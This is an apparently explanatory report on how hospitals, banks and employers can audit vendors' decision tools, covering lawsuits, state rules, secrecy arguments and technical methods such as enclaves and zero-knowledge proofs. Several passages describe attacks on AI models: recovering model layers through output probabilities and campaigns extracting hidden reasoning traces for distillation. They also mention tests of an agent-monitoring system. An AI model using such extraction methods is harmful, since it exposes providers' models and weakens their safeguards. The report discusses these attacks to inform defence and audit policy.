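An employer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation, with each day counting separately. In practice, the risk has been small. In December 2025, the New York State comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations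 at the same companies. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

The small number of complaints is weak evidence of how well employers comply, because an applicant who never receives a notice may not know that software screened them. A missing audit is also hard to interpret, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

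### Who answers for a vendor's hiring tool

An employer whose screening tool excludes a protected group without a good job-related reason can be liable even if it bought the tool in good faith. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case before a federal court in California, will help settle whether the vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that use its screening tools rejected him between 80 and 100 times. He argues that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Workday denies this.

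Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency, which would have brought it directly under discrimination law. The court disagreed because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates for employers. But according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted in 2024 that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed over their own job of rejecting candidates and moving them forward. By this reasoning, a company that sells a tool for sorting applicants is more exposed to discrimination claims than one that sells a spreadsheet, even if an employer uses both to draw up a shortlist.

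In 2025, the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. In March 2026, it ruled on Workday's attempt to dismiss parts of an expanded complaint. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up that decision as "not much, carry on". In June, the judge let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software screens people out using proxies such as employment gaps, which can result from illness or disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. On 6 July, she refused to let Workday appeal one question early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

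That question is whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can sue under federal age discrimination law over a practice that looks neutral but excludes more older people. Two federal appeals courts have said they can't. If the federal appeals court that covers California agrees with them, the largest part of the case could fail, regardless of what the software does.

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate. The plaintiffs can seek evidence of discrimination through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. They may see more of the system this way than the employers that pay for it do. A magistrate judge has issued one ruling on discovery, and CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) presents it as a guide to how such cases will be fought.

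Private lawsuits matter more because federal enforcement is weak. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley's case in a brief to the court. But Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had never sued an employer over AI, even before April 2025, when an executive order told agencies to give less priority to cases about unequal effects. An employer therefore can't count on a federal agency to find what is wrong with its vendor's tool.

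### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limits, and an account of how they had tested it for performance and discrimination. The state repealed the act before it could take effect on 30 June 2026. Its replacement, SB 26-189, omits the act's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

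Colorado's new law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer. It keeps requirements on transparency and documentation (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026), which bind both companies that build AI systems and those that use them (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It also covers banks and healthcare organisations, according to Goodwin. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general has finished the detailed rules by then and a lawsuit by xAI does not delay it. The attorney general published draft rules in August.

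Two parts of the law could help deployers get information even where it doesn't specify what a developer must hand over. Companies will have to explain adverse decisions to the people affected, so employers have a reason to refuse any tool that can't supply an explanation. The law also divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer by relative fault, and cancels contract terms that would shield either from the cost of its own violations, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

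In the example of the nurse, where the vendor's software deleted her former surname, a court would have to weigh the vendor's mistake against the hospital's failure to check her licence by hand, and both sides would need the logs to argue their cases properly.

One of California's two sets of rules is its civil rights regulations on hiring, in force since October 2025. They require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, while the AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. They also allow courts to consider whether an employer tested for bias, how recently and how well it did so, and how it responded to the results. The regulations give employers a reason to test their tools, but no new right to see inside them.

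The second set of rules comes from California's privacy agency. From 2026, businesses must assess the privacy risks before they use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, lending and health care. For uses that began earlier, they have until the end of 2027. If another business supplies the technology, it must provide all the facts available to it that the assessment requires. From January 2027, businesses must also notify people and explain decisions.

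These rules will help employers more than banks or hospitals. California's privacy law does not apply to public bodies or non-profit organisations, which include many hospitals. It also exempts most medical records and much of the data that banks hold on customers. The rules cover only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions, so they may not apply to a company whose recruiters make a real choice from a ranked list. They also require a vendor to share only the facts it already has.

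## Why providers withhold access

When a deployer has no legal right to see something, it has to ask the provider, which can refuse. Some of the usual reasons for refusing are good, but each justifies withholding only certain internals. For example, a provider may have good reason to keep its weights secret but no reason to withhold its test results.

### Trade secrets

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Weights, source code and formulas usually fit this definition, and so does a training dataset that competitors could not easily collect.

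A dispute in Houston shows how much a vendor can withhold from its customer. From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly by scores from EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the statewide average. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to produce an index that placed each teacher in one of five bands. Scores below −2 fell in the lowest band. Scores of −1.99 and −2.01 therefore fell in different bands, although an expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between them.

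In 2012, the district made low scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In each of three school years, between 20% and 25% of those teachers left. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

The district could see little more than the teachers could. It had the scores, general descriptions of the method, and lists of the students linked to each teacher, but SAS refused to show it the algorithms or software. When the teachers demanded these in the lawsuit, the district said it did not have them. It also admitted that it had never checked the scores or paid anyone else to do so.

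The teachers' expert had access to some of the code, far more than any teacher could see, and still failed to reproduce the scores. Each score depended on everyone else's data, so an error in one teacher's records could affect other teachers' scores. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score on its own, because SAS would have to rerun the whole analysis. The district would have to pay again, and other teachers' scores might change.

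In May 2017, the judge, Stephen Smith, refused to dismiss the claim that the district had denied teachers due process, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but said those secrets did not allow the district to violate its employees' rights. In such a case, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

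The decision let the claim continue but did not settle it. Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The due process argument also works only against public bodies, so a private employer using the same software would not have faced it. For a public deployer, though, the case makes the vendor's secrecy a legal risk. SAS could keep its algorithms secret, but the district might have to stop using the scores to fire teachers.

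### When a court weighs secrecy against explanation

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a European Court of Justice case, concerned how much a credit agency must disclose about an automated assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's assessment rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

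A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check this information.

The European judges held that CK was entitled to an explanation, in clear language she could understand, of how the company had actually used her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In the invented credit example used earlier, the bank could tell the rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if the default rate in her postcode had been 7% or less. That would identify the decisive input while revealing little of the formula.

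The judges ruled that a company cannot withhold information just by declaring it protected. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting it may see. The judges also held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

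This right belongs to the person affected, so the mobile phone company could not have used it to find out how the score was produced. But a bank that makes fully automated decisions with a vendor's model may have to give such explanations itself, and the court held that complexity does not remove the duty. The bank therefore needs enough information from its vendor to explain a refusal truthfully.

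Trade secrecy is a good reason not to publish a formula, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. EU rules already let courts restrict access to secret documents to a few people, including at least one person from each side and the lawyers. A hospital and its vendor could similarly agree to give access to one or two named analysts.

### Copying

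A company can train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object when competitors do it without permission, and they worry most about sharing probabilities and reasoning traces, two outputs that would also help an auditor.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that access to output probabilities can expose part of a model. With only ordinary customer access, the researchers recovered the last layer of some OpenAI and Google models for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. After they told the companies in December 2023, Google and then OpenAI restricted how customers could combine output probabilities with another setting, which made the attack much more expensive. The researchers doubted that anyone could extend the attack directly to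 a whole model.

Such restrictions disadvantage deployers. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, reported a very similar discovery at about the same time, and pointed out that customers could use the leak to detect unannounced updates or check which model was answering them. A hospital whose regression test had suddenly failed would want to know both. Finlayson and colleagues found no obvious fix that would preserve both the models' design and the interface's usefulness, and suggested that providers keep the leak as a feature that builds trust.

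By 2026, the companies were more worried about reasoning traces. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said Moonshot had also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The same month, OpenAI complained to US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls traces a prime target in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* and notes that companies typically hide the full text from users.

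The companies tightened their defences in the autumn. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that copiers harvested 90% to 99% less data because of new methods. These included restricting access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had been extracting hidden reasoning from its models since early July. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

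Both companies present copying as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Anthropic argues that copied models approach the abilities of the originals without comparable safeguards, so people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI found that models trained on its exact traces for coding and defensive security work did better than models trained on summaries. This supports hiding the full text from strangers, but the same detail also helps deployers investigate faults.

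O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning text and need it to follow what complex automated systems are doing, since it often contains the first sign that a system is going wrong. This objection is stronger for errors, such as the failed licence check in the nurse's case, than for bias, which reasoning text rarely reveals.

Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation as standard industry practice and says most start-ups and research groups with modest resources have probably distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. But it accepts that nobody should be able to extract reasoning that a developer meant to hide.

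This doesn't make a hospital's audit a serious copying risk, though a provider could not tell from the traffic alone. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. A hospital that ran 400 past applications 20 times each would make 8,000, and its prompts would be highly repetitive, which is one of the signs Anthropic looks for. The provider can tell the audit from copying because it knows who the hospital is and has a contract with it. The danger of copying therefore justifies checking who gets extra outputs and limiting what they can do with them, but not refusing every customer.

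The argument also does not apply to products as simple as the invented credit formula, because a customer could work out that formula from a few queries even if the vendor hid the weights.

### Privacy

Training records can contain medical histories, CVs or bank details, and a provider's logs contain the same kinds of data about other customers' patients and applicants. Providers are right not to hand these over on request. The weights can raise the same concern, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data.

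Checking one person's score can require data about many others. In Houston, a teacher would have needed the test results of all the students in the calculation, including those across the state whose results set the standard of comparison. In Vienna, the expert's list of scores would have included other people's. The European judges handled this conflict as they did the one over trade secrets, so the company must give the data to the authority or court, which decides what the other side may see. They added that companies should try to share information in ways that respect other people's rights, and should not use privacy as a reason to withhold everything.

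Most of the information a deployer needs does not identify anyone. Unless the groups are very small, a vendor can report how often its score was wrong for women over 80, or how many rural hospitals supplied data, without exposing any patient's record. Privacy is also a poor reason to withhold logs of a deploying hospital's own cases, because the hospital already holds those patients' records and is responsible for protecting them.

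### Liability

Providers may also fear that the information they disclose will be used against them in court. A table that shows worse results for one group could support a discrimination claim, and a publisher could learn from a list of data sources that a developer had copied its work. Unlike the other reasons, this one applies most to the records that would reveal a fault.

The fear is reasonable, because in Houston the judge quoted the district's explanation of why it could not recalculate a score as evidence that the system was fragile. The district's letters and policies suggested that it dismissed teachers solely for low scores, although the district denied this.

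Secrecy carries legal risks too. The teachers sued partly because nobody would show them how SAS had calculated their scores, and CK's case reached the European judges because Dun & Bradstreet would not explain hers. A confidentiality agreement can keep bad results from competitors, but a court may still order a company to produce them, and Workday could face such an order. A deployer that does not know about a fault will go on harming people and may be liable for the harm.

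Fear of liability can also discourage testing, because a provider that never compares its system's results across groups has no bad results to disclose. California's hiring rules, by contrast, encourage testing by letting courts take an employer's testing into account, and an employer there may want its vendor's results as well as its own.

### Inability

Sometimes the vendor does not have the information. If it built its hiring tool on another company's model, it probably never saw the training data or weights. It may not receive the model's full reasoning either, since model companies usually hide it. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's interface also drops protected reasoning when someone edits an earlier message, so even a careful vendor may be unable to keep a complete record.

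A vendor that builds on another company's model may not have the records a deployer requests. This is the hardest reason to answer, because pressing the vendor will not produce records it lacks, and the deployer usually has no contract with the model company. But vendors can also overstate what they lack. The vendor wrote the system prompt, connected the tool to other software, stored its own logs and, if it trained the model further, chose the examples. It can also measure the finished tool's errors for each group without knowing anything about the model's internals.

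A buyer should ask the vendor which items it lacks, who holds them, and which items it has but won't share. If nobody has tested the tool on older applicants, for instance, the vendor can run that test. The vendor is also partly responsible for what it lacks, since it could have saved the activations and full traces if it had chosen an open-weight model.

Lacking access does not protect the deployer from legal claims either. The Houston district had no access to SAS's software, but the judge still let its teachers' claim proceed.

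### What the reasons leave uncovered

Few of these reasons apply to test results by group, the target variable or the list of inputs. A competitor could not rebuild a surgical risk score knowing only that it predicts returns to the operating theatre. The list of inputs is more sensitive, since an unusual input may be a vendor's own discovery, but the names alone do not show how the model weighs them. Liability is the main reason for hiding poor results for one group, and a buyer has little cause to accept it, because the product may harm patients or applicants in that group.

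The cards in American hospitals' record systems have disclosed much of this information without revealing the weights or any patient's record.

The table shows whether each reason applies to each item, before the two sides agree on any safeguards.

| Item | Trade secrets | Copying | Privacy | Liability | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, if the model memorised records | Partly | If another company built the model |
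| Activations and full output probabilities | Yes | Yes | Not for the deployer's own cases | Rarely | If another company runs the model |
| Full reasoning traces | Yes | Yes | Not for the deployer's own cases | Partly | If the model company hides them |
| Training records | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | If another company trained the model |
| System prompt | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Logs of the deployer's own cases | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | For steps that another company runs |
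| Test results by group | Rarely | No | Only for very small groups | Yes | Only if nobody has run the tests |
| Target variable | Rarely | No | No | Partly | Rarely |
| List of inputs | Partly | Rarely | No | Partly | Rarely |

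## Giving access without giving the model away

Suppose a hospital wants to test a surgical risk score before buying it. The hospital has the records of 4,000 past patients, including each patient's ethnic group and whether a complication followed. It wants to know the score's error rates for each group, but it can't pass patient records around freely, and the vendor won't hand over weights that someone might copy. If the two sides could bring the model and the records together, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

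| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Complication, marked high-risk | 240 | 65 |
| Complication, not marked | 60 | 35 |
| No complication, marked high-risk | 270 | 72 |
| No complication, not marked | 2,430 | 828 |

The score misses 20% of complications in group A and 35% in group B. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 5 to 25 points, so the hospital would want to know about it before signing anything. These eight numbers identify no patient and reveal almost nothing about the weights. The hard part is producing them, because normally some machine has to hold both the model and the records. There are four main ways to do it:

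| Arrangement | Where the patient records go | Who sees the model | What the hospital gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised environment | The vendor's machines | The vendor | Answers to questions the vendor has approved |
| Secure hardware | A sealed processor that neither side can read | The vendor | Error rates, with a signed statement of what ran |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Usually the vendor | The vendor | Proof that a gap is below a stated limit |
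| Independent assessor | The assessor | The vendor and the assessor | The assessor's report |

### Approved analyses on the provider's machines

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a supervised environment built with its software, PySyft. The vendor loads the model onto a server, along with any logs or training data it is willing to let the hospital's analyst query. It also supplies mock versions with the same format but fake contents. The analyst downloads the mock versions, writes an analysis that runs on them, and submits the code. If the vendor approves, the code runs on the real model and data, and the analyst downloads only the result.

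Governments have long used a similar process. At the US government's research data centres, a researcher with special clearance enters the building without any electronics, writes an analysis on a secure computer, and leaves without the results. An employee reviews the analysis, runs it and sends the results to the researcher. A provider can also build an interface that answers a fixed set of questions, which is cheaper if many customers ask the same ones. But an interface that reports error rates by sex would not help a hospital find out whether a score depends on antibiotic orders. With approved code, the hospital could have the model run again without that input.

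The answers can leak information. Suppose the analyst asks how many complications the score missed among women over 80, and then asks the same question but leaves out the one woman who had surgery on 3 March. The difference between the two answers shows whether the score missed a complication in that woman, even though neither answer names her. Code can also hide the model's weights in what looks like a table of results. The vendor therefore has to read the code carefully and keep track of earlier questions, and the staff time for this is probably the main cost.

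The hospital has two bigger problems. To get error rates for its own patients, it has to send their records to the vendor's server. The vendor also controls that server, so the hospital can't be sure the analysis ran on the model it is about to buy. A supervised environment works best for questions about what the vendor already holds, such as how many rural patients were in the training data.

Testing can also take place at the hospital. MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, lets hospitals keep their data on their own premises (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*). But a vendor that sends out ordinary copies of its model has to trust every hospital that receives one.

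### Sealing the model and the data in a processor

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash (a short identifying code) of the programs loaded into it and signs the hash with that key. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies the idea to public funding decisions, adds that the person checking should send a fresh random number for the chip to include in what it signs, so that nobody can pass off an old signature as new.

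Trask and colleagues, a team from Google, OpenMined and several testing organisations, used an enclave to test a confidential Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on confidential test questions. The hospital and the vendor could follow the same seven steps:

1. The vendor prepares its weights and the code that runs them. The hospital prepares its records and a program that counts errors by group.
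2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. The only special power this gives it is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed hash and checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions so that the two programs will work together.
5. Each side uploads its code and data through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reads the other's code. Either can black out secret parts, provided a check confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
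7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever side they agreed on.

The hospital would receive the eight counts. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the enclave also signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the dataset, and publishes it in a public log. If a dispute arose years later, the hospital could show which model had produced the figures.

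The two sides could instead agree to release all 4,000 individual scores to the hospital, which would match them to ethnic groups so that the ethnicity data never left the hospital. This would suit a European hospital relying on Article 4a of the AI Act, which bars other parties from access to such data (it is unclear whether processing the data in a sealed processor counts as access). But 4,000 scores might be enough to reconstruct a simple formula, so a vendor would probably prefer to release only the counts.

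Enclaves used to be slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small language model in an enclave on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words). The same work cost $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. They also had to compress the model, which lowered its score on a general knowledge exam from 58.9% to 51.4%.

Newer graphics processors have their own sealed memory, so those overheads are largely out of date. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a language model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), encrypting the links between processors can extend the protection across several of them, so a large model no longer has to fit on one. A surgical risk score is usually much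 smaller and would run on an ordinary processor. Trask and colleagues found that the main burden is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

Even with an enclave, both sides have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company won't collude against them, and that the software has no security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on such chips. They point out that repeating a test on different makers' chips would make the result more credible but also make a leak more likely, because compromising one chip is enough to expose the data.

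The Google pilot fell short of its own design in two ways. Some of Google's code relied on proprietary functions that the testers could not inspect, and AVERI, the institute that ran one of the tests, accepted this. Google's services also signed and checked the statement about what had run, so AVERI had to put extra trust in the company whose model it was testing. A hospital should therefore try to use a cloud company with no stake in the product. The pilot's test questions covered subjects such as weapons and self-harm, but MedPerf has used the same kind of sealed Google environment to test encrypted medical imaging models.

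### Proving fairness without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince another person that a statement is true without revealing why. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a code computed from its weights and a random number. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, but the vendor can't later claim that it stands for different ones. The vendor then proves a statement about the committed model. For the hospital, the statement could be:

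"I know weights *W* and a random number *r* such that *C* = Commit(*W*, *r*) and |TPR_A(*W*, *D*) − TPR_B(*W*, *D*)| ≤ *t*."

Here *C* is the published commitment, *D* is the set of test records, TPR_A and TPR_B are the true positive rates for the two groups, and *t* is the largest gap the hospital will accept. In the example the rates are 80% and 65%, so the vendor could prove the statement for *t* = 0.20 but not for *t* = 0.10.

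The hospital would learn only that the gap is at most 20 points, not which group does worse. A score that missed 90% of complications in both groups would also pass, since the gap would be zero. A hospital that accepts this kind of proof should ask for a statement that also sets a minimum share of complications caught in each group.

Researchers have built systems that prove different things under the name of fairness. FairProof, an early one, proves for one decision at a time that the model treats similar people alike. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster successor, PANDA, which proves that no small change to a particular input would change the model's prediction. For a surgical patient, the vendor could prove that a slightly different blood result would not have moved her from "low" to "high". This is useful if she contests her score, but it doesn't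 show how many complications the score misses in her group.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) does check fairness across groups. The provider commits to a model and proves that the gap between groups is small on a first dataset. While the model is in use, each query leaves a commitment that stops the provider from altering the record later. An auditor then picks a random sample of past queries, and the provider proves that the committed model gave those answers and that the gap is still small. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) notes that sampling cuts the number of proofs from a million to 7,600.

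FairZK uses the model's weights, each group's average inputs, and how far individual values stray from those averages, without running the model on anyone's record. The invented credit formula shows why this can work, because its weights and each group's average income and postcode default rate were enough to show that group B would score 60 points lower on average. For a neural network, this information gives only an upper limit on the gap between groups, so a vendor may be unable to prove that a fair model is fair.

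*ZK-SR117* (2026) comes closest to what a bank might need. It proves the gap in approval rates between groups on 32,768 real US mortgage applications, split into 32 batches.

| System | What the provider proves | Largest model reported | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Similar people get the same decision | 130 parameters | About 4 minutes per decision |
| OATH | The gap between groups is small on a sample of real decisions | 42.5 million | Under 10 seconds per query on average |
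| FairZK | The gap cannot exceed a limit, given each group's averages | 47 million | 343 seconds |
| PANDA | Small changes to one input don't change the prediction | 2.9 million | About 5 minutes, plus 10 seconds to check |
| ZK-SR117 | The gap in approval rates on a set of applications | One type of credit model | Under 4 seconds for each of 32 proofs |

These times are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OATH would need 343,000 seconds, or about four days, to audit a network with only 62,000 parameters, which is difficult to reconcile with OATH's own figures. Zhong and colleagues timed a version of PANDA without the steps that hide the weights, though they expect those steps to add little time. But the methods have improved, and many hospital and bank scores are now small enough to prove claims about.

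Proofs take longer for large language models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving one answer for each of 4,000 patients would take about six weeks on one machine.

For the hospital, a bigger obstacle than size may be that the vendor has to see the test records, because in most of these systems the vendor runs its model on them. The proof hides the model but not the records. FairZK is an exception, because the hospital could keep the records and supply averages and ranges for each group. To cover missed complications, the hospital would calculate these figures only for patients who had a complication. Zhong and colleagues mention a method that hides both the model and the input, but it requires the two sides to exchange a lot of data and assumes that the vendor follows the rules.

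Vendors could also use proofs to back up their development records. *ZKBoost* (2026) shows how to prove that a model made of many decision trees, a common type for risk scores, was trained on a particular committed dataset. If the vendor let an auditor inspect that dataset, the hospital would know the auditor had seen the real training data and not a cleaned-up version.

### An assessor that reports to every deployer

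A hospital that lacks the staff to do this could rely on an independent assessor, which would be allowed to see more than any deployer and would report its findings to all of them. The developers of the most advanced AI models have started trying this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, were beginning to get much the same access as the company's own employees. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, METR sees the evidence and publishes its conclusions.

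For the surgical score, several hospitals and the vendor would first agree on an assessor and on what it may publish. The vendor would give the assessor access to its model, development records and test results, and the hospitals would supply patient records. The assessor would measure error rates at each hospital and look for causes in the target variable and the labels. Each hospital would get its own figures and a common report.

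Pooling data across hospitals would also help with small groups. A hospital with 100 complications in group B could not tell a true positive rate of 90% from one of 85%, but ten such hospitals together could. But in Europe, hospitals relying on Article 4a might not be allowed to share ethnicity data, even with an assessor.

The assessor would then hold the secrets of every developer it assesses, which makes it a target for attackers. METR (2026) describes precautions that include security tests and audits at least once a year and regular reviews of who has access. METR also reports two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information either time.

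Deployers also have to ask what the assessor left out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* openly describes what METR held back in its pilot. METR objected to relatively few of the redactions companies wanted. It sometimes withheld unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a hospital choosing between two vendors needs that comparison. These choices may have been sensible for a first attempt, and METR wants clearer standards for disclosure next time.

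*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make such assessors credible. They should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should use several assessors and let them publish their disagreements. Assessors should also disclose what access they had, which matters because companies use similar words for different arrangements. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised.

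The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is New York City's law on hiring audits, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Assessors like METR are unlikely to fill this role for hospitals and banks. METR's proposal for informing the public is about loss-of-control risks, the danger that people can no longer control advanced AI systems. The work is also labour-intensive. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing just OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Assessors will not do that much work for free on a small vendor's surgical score. Hospitals that use the same score could share the cost, and the assessor would then not depend on the vendor for income.

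### One model and one dataset

A signed result or a proof applies to a particular model and a particular dataset. If the vendor chose a dataset from big-city hospitals, a valid proof can still reveal little about rural patients. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a certified result may not hold on fresh data, and they recommend test data independent of the model. The hospital should therefore use its own records and withhold them until the vendor has committed to a model. Even then, the result describes past patients, and next year's patients may differ.

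The data can also be wrong. While building ZK-SR117, its developers found that a special code in the mortgage records had distorted the fairness figure. They corrected this and published their data-cleaning rules, but a proof based on the uncorrected records would have been valid even though the figure was misleading. Similarly, the manufacturer of the care-management score could have given a valid but misleading proof that its cost predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients.

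An audit result from March also does not show which model is running in June. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by keeping the model in an enclave after the audit. The enclave checks the model's hash before loading it, and signs each answer to show that it came from the audited version. OATH samples past queries for the same purpose. Both methods require the vendor's cooperation for as long as the product is in use, and a hospital without that cooperation has to rely on regression tests instead.

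The hash also has to cover more than the model. When the hiring tool could not find the nurse's licence, the fault was in the software that cleaned her CV. A signature on the model alone would have shown only that nobody had changed the model. But if the hash also covers the cleaning software, the system prompt and the threshold, it will change whenever the vendor fixes a minor bug, and the hospital will have to decide each time whether to repeat the test.

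## What deployers need in order to obtain and use access

A deployer needs bargaining power to get more access than the law guarantees, and it can use that access only if it has people who can analyse what they see. The best evidence on bargaining comes from American cities, and the best on staff and skills from American hospitals.

### What vendors told American cities

Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). Vendors often refused to share weights or training data, and three employees said vendors had also refused to break down accuracy by demographic group.

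In one city, a vendor told an official that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". The city's policy treated that answer as unacceptable and required an AI review before any purchase, so she rejected the product. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Another city was already using a gunshot detection system whose vendor supplied neither test results nor advice on how to test it, so staff devised their own measures.

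Rejecting a product keeps a doubtful system away from residents, but the deployer still won't get the missing figures unless the vendor wants the sale enough to provide them. Some vendors were open from the start. For example, a drone company disclosed its system's limits, and the city wrote rules that kept the drones out of places where they were inaccurate.

A city has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, when it knows the least about the system. The cities had to sign before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, and after harms appeared, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

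Many purchases involve no bargaining. Below a certain price, an employee can pay with a city card and accept the vendor's standard terms. A city can also adopt a contract that another government has already negotiated, usually without changing it. Vendors also added AI features to software the cities already used, sometimes without letting the cities opt out.

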